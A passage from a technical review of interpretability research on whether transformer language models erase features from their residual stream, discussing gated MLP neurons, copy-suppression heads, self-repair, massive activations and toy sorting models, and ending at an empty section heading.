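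Dam and Gopalakrishnan divide all neurons into "strengthening" and "weakening" ones, depending only on whether the dot product of input and output weights is positive or negative (after allowing for the scaling that normalisation applies to each dimension). Between 53% and 91% of the neurons in the layers they examined are strengthening. Many small subtractions by such neurons can add up. Averaged over all directions in a stream with d dimensions, the share that a layer removes through its neurons' linear inputs is about

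−(1/d) × (the sum of G (w_in · w_out) over all neurons)

if one ignores normalisation. Suppose a layer has four neurons per dimension. Three are closed strengthening neurons, each with G = −0.15 and w_in · w_out = 0.5. They remove 3 × 0.15 × 0.5, or 22.5%, of an average direction. The remaining neurons could change this total a great deal, but in seven of the ten gated models the contributions of open neurons nearly cancel out. Overall, the MLPs remove 15–46% of an average direction.

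To find out which neurons subtract the previous layer's output, Dam and Gopalakrishnan broke down the result of their removal test by group.

| Group | Contribution to removing the previous layer's output, ten gated models |
|---|---|
| Strengthening, gate closed | 71–140% of the MLP's total subtraction |
| Weakening, gate open | Removes 1.5–11.5% of the output |
| Strengthening, gate open | Adds back 1.2–6.9% of the output |
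| Weakening, gate closed | Within 1.3% of zero |

The neurons that match the usual picture of an eraser are weakening neurons with open gates. They subtract, most of all in OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini, but they are not the main source of subtraction in any of the ten models. Neurons with opposed weights are more important in ungated models. They produce the subtraction in Pythia-160m, whose MLPs remove 36% of the previous layer's output and whose median input-output cosine is −0.36, and in GPT-2 and GPT-2 medium, where the median is only about −0.10. The 2021 picture of erasing neurons therefore fits some older architectures better than the gated ones that most current models use.

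The subtraction by closed gates isn't specific to any one feature. In nine of the ten gated models, the MLP's response to a small change along the previous layer's output was within 9% of its response to a change in a random direction. In the tenth, Phi-3-mini, the difference was 20%. A few neurons that erase specific features could still be hidden in these averages, and Dam and Gopalakrishnan note that finding them would require a dictionary of features.

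Old features could disappear even if no component specifically targeted them. If every layer removed 25% of a feature and nothing restored it, 32% would remain after four layers and 6% after ten. No component would have to recognise the feature or wait until later layers had finished with it. The projection ratio would fall steadily, starting in the layer after the one that wrote the feature, whereas a dedicated eraser would cause a sudden drop like the one Janiak and colleagues measured in GELU-4L. In practice, the decline is less uniform because the MLPs amplify between a fifth and a third of directions. Attention heads and MLPs also write along the direction of the previous layer's output for reasons unrelated to that output's presence, and in the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE-1B-7B this more than offsets the subtraction.

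### Changing the neurons to see what happens

The strongest causal evidence comes from retraining. Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B on 249 million tokens while gradually shrinking the negative part of its gate function to zero. The share of the previous layer's output that the MLPs removed fell from 34% to essentially none, and neighbouring layers' outputs no longer opposed each other. An otherwise identical run with the normal gate function kept both the removal and the opposition. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same change also ended the opposition between neighbouring layers. The models did not learn to replace the leak with depletion neurons, at least in the 118 million tokens of training after the negative part was gone.

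Both models became worse at predicting text, by 0.165 nats for Qwen and 0.341 nats for Llama. This doesn't show that they need to erase, because negative gate values have other uses. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong and colleagues, 2026) blocks the negative inputs of a small set of neurons and finds that this particularly harms the model's handling of grammar. A control ablation that raised the overall prediction error by the same amount did more harm than this on tests unrelated to grammar. Some of the decline in Qwen and Llama may come from disrupting such uses, or from changing a model that was already trained. For Qwen, the gap to the control run was still closing when training stopped.

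For a cleaner comparison, Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained small models (51 million parameters) from scratch, with and without the negative part of the gate function. Without it, the MLPs still removed about a third as much as with it, entirely through weakening neurons. The prediction errors were nearly equal (3.439 nats without and 3.441 with), although they couldn't have detected a difference below about 0.01 nats with two runs of each kind. So training produces neurons that subtract what they read even when no leak is available, but the extra subtraction from the leak had no detectable benefit at this model size.

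During OLMo-1B's training, weakening neurons with open gates were the first to subtract, and strengthening neurons with closed gates took over later. The MLPs removed 0.4% of the previous layer's output after 2 billion training tokens and 30% after 3 trillion. If the model first learned to erase specific features and the leak then made this unnecessary, some of the early weakening neurons should have lost or changed their function. Researchers could test this by following individual neurons through the checkpoints that OLMo-1B's developers released from throughout its training.

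Gerstner, AlQuabeh and colleagues returned to depletion neurons in *Weakening Neurons* (2026) and, according to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, found that these neurons have a strong effect when their gate values are negative. In that state, a weakening neuron adds to the direction it reads, as in the last row of the first table, so a large effect would be evidence of reinforcement, not erasure.

Showing that a depletion neuron erases requires tracking a specific vector. The conditional depletion neurons in the middle of OLMo-1B would be a sensible place to repeat the causal test that Janiak and colleagues ran on attention heads. Dam and Gopalakrishnan came closest to this, but they measured large groups of neurons and the outputs of whole layers, which can contain many features.

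## Is suppressing a prediction the same as erasing a feature?

Suppressing a prediction is different from erasing a feature, although one component can do both. Suppression lowers the score of a token that the model would otherwise favour. It does this by reducing a vector that the unembedding still uses to compute that score, so the output changes. Erasure removes a vector that nothing later in the model uses, so it should hardly change the output. For many of the heads and neurons that researchers cite as erasers, the evidence shows only suppression.

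### Heads that lower the score of a repeated word

The best-studied examples are two attention heads in GPT-2 small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found them in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The model scores it above "John" 99.3% of the time, by an average of 3.56 logits.

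To find the heads that directly affect this difference, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on the same kind of sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the path from the head to the final scores that bypasses other heads. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, the "name movers", attend to "Mary" and raise its score. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 (layer number first) also attend to names but lower their scores. As a check, the researchers multiplied the stream vector at a name's position after the first MLP by the negative of the head's W_OV and computed the resulting scores. The name was among the top five in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head.

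On this task, the two heads work against the correct answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that the heads limit the loss when the model is confidently wrong. *Copy Suppression* tested head 10.7, which it calls L10H7, on ordinary web text and found a more specific function. For example, in the text "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because the word is already there. At "and", L10H7 responds to this prediction by attending to the position of "love". It then writes a vector that lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

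The head's weights fit this description. For 95.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, if the model is predicting that token, the head's attention score is highest for an earlier occurrence of the same token. In 84.7% of cases, a token that the head attends to is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. The researchers then kept only the part of the head's output that came from the 5% of earlier tokens the model was predicting most strongly and that lowered those tokens' own scores, and replaced the rest with averages. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output.

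L10H7 subtracts along a direction because earlier components wrote along it. But the vector it subtracts comes from the position of "love", and the prediction at "and" only determines where the head attends. The causal test on the GELU-4L heads kept attention patterns fixed, so it would not have detected this kind of dependence. Researchers looking for heads that erase features should therefore also remove the earlier components' output from the input that determines attention.

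Most of L10H7's effect on the model's loss goes straight to the output rather than through later components, as one would expect of suppression. It is less clear how much of the earlier heads' output remains. In the sentences about Mary and John, some later heads adjust to what the name movers wrote, relying mostly on parts that don't lie along the name's unembedding vector. Subtracting along that vector alone would leave those parts unchanged. The 76.9% figure measures effects on the output, so it doesn't rule out that L10H7 also cancels some of the rest.

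*Copy Suppression* considers three reasons why training might produce such heads. The heads could reduce overconfidence, correct early heads that copy words too readily, or stop the current token from predicting itself in models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. Removing L10H7's direct effect does turn GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident on balance, though this could be a side effect. The third reason can't be the whole explanation, because weaker versions of these heads occur in Pythia models, which use separate matrices for embedding and unembedding. All three explanations concern the prediction and don't require the head to free space in the residual stream.

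### Suppression neurons and suppression features

Some MLP neurons also lower the scores of particular tokens. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* looked for these suppression neurons in five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starting weights, by comparing each neuron's output weights with every token's unembedding vector. For a suppression neuron, most of the cosine similarities are close to zero and a few are strongly negative, so their distribution has high kurtosis (heavy tails) and negative skew. For prediction neurons, which raise the scores of a few tokens, the distribution also has high kurtosis, but its skew is positive.

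In all five copies, prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the model onwards, until suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them at the very end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters gave largely the same result. These models use separate matrices for embedding and unembedding, so sharing one matrix isn't the cause.

This classification ignores the input weights. A suppression neuron might subtract something it reads, or it might lower a token's score in response to an unrelated feature of the text. In GPT-2, neurons with opposed input and output weights are mostly in the earlier layers, so most suppression neurons near the output probably don't subtract what they read.

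*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons, which have close counterparts in separately trained copies of a model, during training. These neurons became steadily more common, especially in later layers, where they were also the most likely to remain universal. Setting their outputs to zero changed the model's predictions, while doing the same to all the other neurons changed them very little. Universal neurons include several types besides suppression neurons, so this result is only weak evidence about suppression in particular. If it does apply to suppression neurons, it counts against the idea that they only clear vectors nothing reads, because removing neurons that did only that should barely change the predictions.

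A whole head may be too coarse a unit for finding suppression. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) estimate that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles. They trained sparse autoencoders on the concatenated outputs of all the heads in a layer, which let them use each feature's direction to identify the heads that write it. In GPT-2 small they found a family of copy-suppression features, as well as others for predicting names and detecting duplicate tokens.

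A suppression feature describes what an attention layer writes to the residual stream, but not what the stream already contained. Suppose the feature lowers the score of "love" by 3. If earlier components had raised that score to 4, the feature cancels most of a prediction. If the score was 0, there was no prediction to cancel, and the feature only makes "love" less likely. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring the stream as well as the feature.

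### Do the last layers clear out obsolete features?

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, make the most explicit proposal that models remove features they no longer use. They deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Changing the middle layers had little effect on predictions, but changing the first layer severely damaged them, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia. From these and other experiments, they inferred four stages of processing. In the fourth, "residual sharpening", the last layers eliminate obsolete features that add noise to the prediction.

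They base this stage mainly on three measurements. First, prediction neurons are most common at about 85% of the model's depth, after which suppression neurons become more common and peak in the final layers. Second, the MLPs' output vectors are longest near the end in all 11 models. Third, they applied the unembedding to the residual stream after every layer and computed the entropy of the resulting prediction, which is low when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens and high when it is spread over many.

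None of these measurements tests whether a feature disappears. Long outputs and changing entropy would also occur if the last layers only adjusted the scores. In some Pythia models the entropy rises at the end, so the last layers flatten the prediction instead of sharpening it. Lad and colleagues write that suppression neurons may delete earlier features, lower the probability of invalid tokens or calibrate the model's confidence.

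Counting suppression neurons may even miss neurons that erase features later layers no longer need. Suppose layer 15 used a feature to work out what a pronoun refers to, and the feature has no particular connection to any next token. The feature's direction will overlap slightly with thousands of unembedding vectors, positively with some and negatively with others. A neuron that removes the feature will therefore slightly raise many tokens' scores and lower many others. The distribution of the neuron's effects will have neither heavy tails nor negative skew, so the method won't classify it as a suppression neuron.

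In one case study, Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell from a single neuron's activation whether the next token would end in "ing". The best probes used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model itself, which suggests that these neurons are closely involved in the prediction.

The last layer is also a poor place to look for erasure, because removing something there helps only if it changes the prediction, as with the depletion neurons in that layer. A feature could still be obsolete in a weaker sense if earlier layers have finished using it and it affects the output through the unembedding only by accident. The results are compatible with this, but showing it would require finding such a feature and measuring how much of it the last layer subtracts.

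### Self-repair

Removing a component often harms the prediction less than its contribution suggests. This can happen because an eraser no longer has anything to subtract, or because a backup component becomes active when the writer is missing. Researchers call this effect self-repair and have often used it as evidence of erasure, even though either mechanism can produce it. In the table, the writer adds 3 to the score of the right token, and removing it lowers the score by only 1 with either an eraser or a backup.

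| Later component | Its contribution in a normal run | Its contribution without the writer | Total score, normal run | Total score without the writer | Cost of removing the writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eraser | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup | 0 | +2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unrelated opponent | −2 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 3 |

To tell an eraser from a backup, we have to look at both the drop in performance and what the later component contributes in a normal run.

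Both occur in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%, because other heads began to copy the right name. *Copy Suppression* measured how much each later head's contribution changed and attributed 39% of the self-repair on this task to the two negative heads. These heads attend less to the name once the name movers no longer predict it, so they lower its score less.

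McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found a similar mixture in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how much each later layer then contributed to the score of the model's top prediction. After they replaced attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They call this compensation the Hydra effect. Several later MLPs that normally lower the top prediction's score also lowered it less, which they interpret as erasure or memory management.

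These responses are strongest in the middle layers, where together they restore about 70% of the lost score. The MLPs' share of the response grows with depth, and they account for almost all of it after a replacement at layer 23 of 32. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads exist because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model during training. But Chinchilla also repairs itself, and DeepMind trained it without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair.

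The only evidence that these MLPs erase anything is each layer's contribution to the score of one token. An MLP can lower that score without removing anything else that an attention layer wrote. McGrath and colleagues observed MLPs suppressing predictions in a way that depends on earlier layers, and they list whether this effect extends to features as an open question.

Some self-repair doesn't involve a later head or neuron at all. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, by Rushing and Nanda, removed single heads on ordinary text and found that the final layer normalisation makes up for part of the loss. Removing a head usually shortens the final stream vector, so the model divides it by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. If S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor after it, the score changes by

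(S/S′ − 1) × (original score) − (S/S′) × (the head's direct effect)

assuming that the replacement contributes nothing to the score. Suppose the original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.30 − 0.51, or −0.21, even though the head contributed 0.5. A change of only 2% in the divisor has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, measured on the 2% of tokens where each head matters most. They describe this figure as a rough indication. In their summary of the paper, they call it a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if self-repair restored 60% of a head's direct effect, that 30% would be half of the repair.

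They give no comparable figure for neurons because small changes to the experiment could have changed it considerably. They show that a few neurons in the last MLP often do much of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. These neurons often lower the right token's score in a normal run and lower it less when the head is removed, as the eraser in the table does.

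The neurons that do this vary with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda suggest a connection to suppression neurons, each of which affects a narrow set of tokens. A general mechanism for clearing the head's output should involve the same neurons more consistently.

### A test that separates suppression from erasure

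An experimenter can distinguish suppressing a prediction from erasing a feature by restoring what a component removed and testing which later parts of the model use it. Let v be the vector that a component suspected of erasing a feature subtracts from the residual stream. In one run, the experimenter adds v back only to the final residual stream, where only the unembedding can read it. In another, the experimenter adds v to the input of every later head and MLP but leaves v itself out of the final stream. The experimenter repeats both runs with a random vector of the same length as a control.

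| Effect of restoring v for the unembedding | Effect of restoring v for later layers | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Raises particular tokens' scores far more than the control | Similar to the control | Prediction suppression |
| Similar to the control | Similar to the control | Erasure of a feature with no reader left |
| Similar to the control | Larger than the control | Later layers still respond to the feature |
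| Far larger than the control | Larger than the control | The output and later layers both respond to it |

The control is necessary because almost any vector slightly changes a token's score through the unembedding. If the token's unembedding vector has length 1 and we ignore normalisation, a random vector of length 10 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small typically changes the score by about 0.36. A vector of the same length along the unembedding vector changes it by 10, so suppression should be easy to recognise.

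*Copy Suppression* comes closest to this test because it measured L10H7's direct effect on the output separately from the head's effect through later components. The evidence for classifying the other cases as suppression or erasure is weaker.

| Case | What the component lowers | Known or likely reader | Best current description |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 in GPT-2 small | The score of a word already in the text | Mostly the unembedding | Suppression |
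| Suppression neurons in the last layers | The scores of a few tokens | The unembedding | Suppression |
| Late MLPs in the Chinchilla model | The score of the top prediction | The unembedding | Suppression; effect on other features unknown |
| Cancelling heads in Pythia | The score of the correct label | The unembedding | Suppression, mostly independent of the heads that support the label |
| Token detectors in OPT | The current token's score, and possibly its identity | Unknown | Suppression, possibly with erasure |
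| Layer 2 heads in GELU-4L | Most of an early head's output | Not tested | Closest to erasure |

Even the GELU-4L heads might help the model's prediction. The vector they remove would favour "bottom" over "top" regardless of the text, so leaving it in the stream could bias the output. Restoring it only for the unembedding would show how large this bias is.

Some components oppose each other in layers too early for this to be mainly about the next token's score. Patrawala and colleagues compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers' contributions have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and the opposition is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. This opposition develops during training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent opposition after 5% of training, but it had begun to appear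 by 21%.

They also scaled one layer's contribution to the next layer's input. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and shrinking it weakened the opposition. When they removed it completely, some layers wrote in the missing direction instead, much as a backup component would. The opposition is therefore at least partly a response to what the previous layer wrote.

One analysis of Llama 3.1 8B covered the 50 directions that contributed most to a layer's output. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the next layer tended either to cancel a change along these directions completely or to amplify it by about half. This suggests selective removal, but about three-quarters of all directions had negative eigenvalues, which also fits Dam and Gopalakrishnan's finding that gated MLPs subtract a little of almost everything.

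This opposition doesn't fit the usual account of erasure well either. If the next layer removes a feature, no other later layer can use it first, whereas a model freeing space could wait until several layers had used it. The untested idea that the next layer rejects wrong candidates would fit this timing better. The opposition also seems separate from prediction suppression, since Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent opposition between neighbouring layers in the GPT-2 models, where researchers first described both copy suppression and suppression neurons.

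## Do models remove the very large activations they create?

In most models that researchers have examined, the last layers remove these very large activations. One or two early MLPs write enormous values into a few entries of the residual stream at the first token, and the last layers write values of about the same size with the opposite sign. This subtraction is easy to measure and occurs in models with billions of parameters. But the values are nearly the same in every text, which makes them much easier to cancel than an ordinary feature.

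### A few enormous entries

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the first systematic account of these activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They call an entry of the stream a massive activation if its size exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. Later papers also call it a spike. In Llama 2 7B, whose stream has 4,096 entries, only entries 1415 and 2533 spike, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Across 100 texts, the two largest values averaged 2,557 and −1,507 (standard deviations 141 and 83). The median entry is about 0.2. Llama 2 13B has spikes only at the first token, and Mixtral 8x7B also has them at other punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of".

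Very large activations appear abruptly, in layer 2 of Llama 2 7B and layer 4 of Llama 2 13B. In the 7B model, they stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. Sun, Chen and colleagues found the same rise, plateau and fall in models from the Mistral, Falcon, OPT and GPT-2 families. This is consistent with GPT-2 XL, where the length of the residual stream vector at the first position rises and then falls.

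Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that 31,887 of Llama 2 7B's 32,000 tokens cause a spike when they come first in the text. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers process it in the same way in every text. This turns its vector towards a direction that an early MLP strongly amplifies. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the amplification to individual neurons in six models. In Llama 3.2 1B, one of the 8,192 neurons in the second layer's MLP writes nearly the whole spike. In the other five models, the spike comes from two or three neurons.

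### Why models create spikes

A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to attend somewhere. Many heads in this situation attend to the position of a spike, which researchers call an attention sink.

Normalisation is why heads can find this position. At the first token of Llama 2 7B, the two spiking entries alone give the stream a length of about 2,970, so RMSNorm divides every entry by about 46. The spiking entries become 55 and −33. If the other entries are typically about 0.5, they become about 0.01, compared with about 1 without the spike. Heads therefore read almost the same vector at this position whatever the token is.

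An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, observed that heads retrieve comparatively short vectors from these positions. A head that puts 90% of its attention on the sink adds little from there and has only 10% left for the rest of the text, so its output shrinks. They conclude that sinks let heads scale down their output depending on the text. They trained five versions of GPT-2, and only the two whose attention could do this scaling another way developed no spikes. Adding a fixed learned vector to the attention output didn't prevent spikes.

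Trained models depend heavily on their spikes. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the spikes in Llama 2 7B to zero in the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%, and the model could no longer predict text. Setting the spikes to their average values instead changed almost nothing. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing an early MLP's output at only the first token stops the attention sink from forming in Llama 3 8B.

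The effect was weaker in Llama 3.2 1B, where Mao and colleagues prevented the spike by changing one entry of the MLP's input. The first token's average share of attention in the next layer fell from 0.89 to 0.46. If heads spread their attention evenly over a ten-token sentence, the share would be 0.29, so part of the sink probably remained.

Models can also learn to work without spikes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch. In one version, they changed where the model normalises its vectors, and the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 92. That version predicted text as well as the original, and nearly as many of its heads had sinks. So heads in ordinary models use the spike to form sinks, but they can form sinks without it.

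### The layers that cancel them

To find out how spikes end, Sun, Canziani and colleagues examined what each attention layer and MLP writes into the spiking entries. In the middle of the model, these contributions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike. Near the end, one or more components write values that match the spike in size but have the opposite sign, so the entries return to a normal size. This rules out burial. The table shows which layers cancel the spike.

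| Model | Number of layers | MLPs that cancel the spike | Attention layers that cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | Layer 31 | None |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | Layer 39 | Layer 40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | Layer 32 | None |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | Layer 27 | Layer 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | Layers 45, 46 and 47 | Layer 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | Layers 35 and 36 | None |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | None | Layer 40 |

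Attention layers take part in removing the spike in four of the seven models, and in Qwen3 14B the last attention layer removes it alone. At the first token, every head attends entirely to that token, so the heads can cancel the spike if their value-output maps together reverse it. Elhage and colleagues had looked for the same combination of negative eigenvalues and attention to the current token in single heads.

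Within the MLPs, a few neurons probably write most of the spike, and a few others probably remove most of it. In Llama 2 7B, An and colleagues found extreme output weights in the MLPs of layer 2, which writes the spike, and of the last two layers. These weights belong to a few neurons that also have extreme activations, mainly at the first token and at tokens with little meaning. The neurons in the last two layers are good candidates for eraser neurons, although the evidence is correlational. Silencing them and measuring how much of the spike remains would test this directly.

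For this model, An and colleagues describe the cancellation as gradual, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues list only layer 31. Both descriptions could be right if layer 31 removes most of the spike and layer 32 removes the rest.

Neither study reports how much of the spike remains, but the cancellation has to be fairly exact to be useful. In the example above, the rest of the stream has a length of about 32. If 10% of the spike remained, the spike's length would be about 300, and it would still dominate the normalised vector. The spike and the rest would be equally long if about 1% of the spike remained. The requirement is looser in practice, because the rest of the stream usually grows by the last layers. Even so, removing 90.7%, as the heads in GELU-4L typically do, might not be enough.

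Not every model removes its very large activations. In the standard transformer that *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) uses as a baseline, the largest values appear after layer 7, persist, and keep rising before the output layer.

### A trigger and a fixed amount

The late layers can't be subtracting a constant at every token, because this would create new spikes at tokens that had none. At a token with a spike, an MLP's input after normalisation contains little besides the spike, so the spike itself almost certainly triggers the subtraction.

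But the normalized input to a late layer barely changes with the size of the spike. If the spike were 20% larger, RMSNorm would divide by a number 20% larger, and the spiking entries would still come out at 55 and −33. The layer would subtract the same amount and leave the extra 20%, or about 510 in the larger entry. So the layer subtracts a nearly constant, learned amount whenever a spike is present. This works because the early MLP writes nearly the same spike every time.

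The natural variation in Llama 2 7B may already be too large for a single fixed subtraction. The larger entry has a standard deviation of 141, so a fixed subtraction would typically leave an error about 700 times the size of the median entry. Once one layer has removed most of the spike, the remainder dominates the stream less, and a later layer can detect its size and correct the error. This could be why several models use two or more layers to remove the spike, although that is only an inference from the arithmetic.

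Testing this requires a different experiment from the one on GELU-4L. If the spike were subtracted from the late layer's input, normalisation would enlarge everything else about 90 times, which alone could change the layer's output. Scaling the spike up or down by 20% would largely avoid this problem. If the late layer's output hardly changed, the amount it writes would be fixed. If the output also changed by 20%, it would depend on the spike's size in some way that the argument above doesn't account for.

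Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed the spike early in the model. The same intervention would show whether the late layers write their opposing values only in response to a spike. If these layers still wrote their usual values, the final residual stream would contain a spike of the opposite sign.

### Room in the stream or a usable output

Cancelling a spike frees very little space for later computation, because it clears only a few entries at a few positions and, in most of these models, very little computation follows. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the last MLP finishes the removal, so only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow. In four other models, a single MLP follows the removal. Llama 2 7B is the only model in which another attention layer follows.

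*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) provides some evidence that a lack of room doesn't cause the spikes. It gives models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel from which they produce their answer. The models recreated the first-token spike inside that channel, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made the spike stronger.

A better explanation for the late removal is that it protects the final normalisation. If the spike stayed, the normalised vector at the first position would be almost the same whatever the first token was, and so would the model's prediction of the second token. Removing the spike makes the first token's other features, which the spike had buried, readable again.

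Only positions with spikes get this benefit, because the final normalisation treats each position separately. In a 4,096-token text with two spikes, preventing the removal might raise the prediction error by 5 nats at each spike. The average error would then rise by only 0.0024 nats, so an experimenter could easily miss the damage without measuring those positions separately. In models that start the removal before their last attention layer, preventing it could also strengthen the attention sink in that layer and affect other positions.

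The timing is consistent with models removing a signal once later layers no longer use it. In six of the seven models, no attention layer comes after the removal is complete, so no head could still use the sink. But the spike also has to be gone before the output is computed, so we can't tell from these models whether the timing depends on when heads stop using the sink or on the output.

A hybrid model separates them better. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) studies models that use full attention in a few layers and linear attention, which takes less computation, in the rest. In a 1.3-billion-parameter example, layer 11 writes a spike, heads in the full-attention layer 12 use its position as a sink, and an update in the same layer cancels most of it. This cancellation comes right after the spike's main use, although the spike isn't about to reach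 the output. The paper also describes spikes that persist between full-attention layers, so immediate removal isn't a general rule even in hybrids.

Spikes are a strong case of erasure by the three-part standard of proof. The removal is large, it almost certainly depends on the spike being present, and no attention heads remain at the end of the model to use the sink. Checking for the same information in other directions matters less here than for most features, because a spike is nearly constant and carries little information beyond marking its position.

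The removal of spikes is only limited evidence that models erase ordinary features. It shows that training can produce components that write a signal, use it and then subtract it, even in large models. But a spike has a nearly fixed size and direction, and it largely determines the number by which normalisation divides the stream. For an ordinary feature, both the feature and the divisor vary with the text, so a late layer would have to measure the feature to remove it accurately. L0H2's output in GELU-4L is limited evidence for the same reason, because it also seems to vary little with the words.

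The incentive to remove an ordinary feature is also far weaker. Suppose a feature's vector is 10% as long as the stream and at right angles to everything else in it. Removing the feature shortens the stream by 0.5%, so normalisation makes every other feature only about 0.5% larger. Removing the spike in the Llama 2 7B example makes the other features about 90 times larger. The best explanation for why models remove spikes is therefore unlikely to explain why they erase ordinary features, if they do.

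## Are features erased because later layers do not need them?

Lack of need can't fully explain why a model erases a feature. Training adjusts the weights to lower the prediction error, and subtracting a vector that nothing later reads doesn't change the error. Weight decay, which is commonly added to training and shrinks all weights slightly at every step, would work against an eraser that brought no benefit. So training should favour an eraser only if the old feature does some harm, for example by interfering with what later components read. The claim is therefore that nothing still uses the feature when the model removes it, so the removal does no harm, and that leaving the feature in place would make the predictions worse.

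A feature can become unneeded because the layers that use it have already run, or because the text has reached a point where the feature no longer helps to predict what follows. Researchers find it hard to know when either happens in a large language model, but in small models trained on artificial tasks they can find out, or even make it happen.

### Leftovers in models that sort

The models in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* have two layers with one attention head each. They read 16 or 32 different whole numbers and write them out from smallest to largest. The final residual stream is a sum of five vectors:

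x = e + a_1 + m_1 + a_2 + m_2

Here e is the token's embedding, a_1 and a_2 are the outputs of the two attention layers, and m_1 and m_2 are the outputs of the two MLPs. In 17 of 40 trained models, sorting depended on the second attention layer. The researchers ran each of these "two-stage" models on 500 random sequences, subtracted a_1 or m_1 partway through, and checked whether its top prediction changed.

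| Vector subtracted | When | Models | Agreement with the normal run |
|---|---|---|---|
| a_1 | After the first MLP has read it | All 17 | At least 98.5%, mean 99.9% |
| m_1 | Just before the final normalisation and readout | 12 of 17 | At least 91%, mean 97.6% |
| m_1 | Just before the final normalisation and readout | The other 5 | 2–47% |

The agreement rates are for single output numbers, so small differences add up over a sequence. If the changes were independent, about 68% of 16-number sequences would stay unchanged at 97.6% agreement, and about 98% at 99.9% agreement. The first MLP's output is therefore nearly, but not entirely, redundant at the readout in the 12 standard models.

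The researchers subtracted the leftovers themselves in these experiments, so the results show that the leftovers are mostly unneeded, but not that the models erase them. The paper describes a_1 as "discarded" after the first MLP has read it, but doesn't measure how much of a_1 remains in a normal run. The first MLP might have written −a_1 as part of m_1. Subtracting a_1 again would then have left −a_1 in the stream, and the predictions could still have stayed the same if no later component reads that direction. Computing the projection ratio of a_1 in the unmodified models would settle whether they erase it.

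The paper also concludes that the readout of the 12 standard models needs only e, a_2 and m_2. But when the researchers removed m_1, the readout still received a_1. They don't report removing a_1 and m_1 together.

Another of their experiments suggests that erasing e and a_1 from the stream would have helped these models little. The researchers gave the second attention layer only m_1 as input, instead of e + a_1 + m_1. In 13 two-stage models, its attention weights hardly changed (the total difference averaged less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 2), and sorting accuracy fell by at most 0.05%. In these models, e and a_1 barely affect the second attention layer, either because m_1 is much larger or because the layer's weights filter out the directions of e and a_1. Two other models, both with 1,024 possible values, relied more on the rest of the stream.

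Of the five models that still need m_1 at the readout, four have 1,024 possible values and the fifth has 512. Larger ranges make sorting harder for a model of a given size, so if models cleared old vectors because they were short of space, these five should be the most likely to do so. Their readouts still use m_1, but five models are too few to show a pattern.

Some sorting models also write vectors that they don't need. With 128 possible values, about three-quarters of the models sort perfectly without their second attention layer, although that layer still adds its output to the residual stream. This fits the argument about incentives, since removing a useless but harmless vector wouldn't lower the training loss. A two-layer model also has few places where a leftover vector could do harm. The researchers trained four-layer models too, but didn't repeat the subtraction tests on them.

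### Coins that no longer matter

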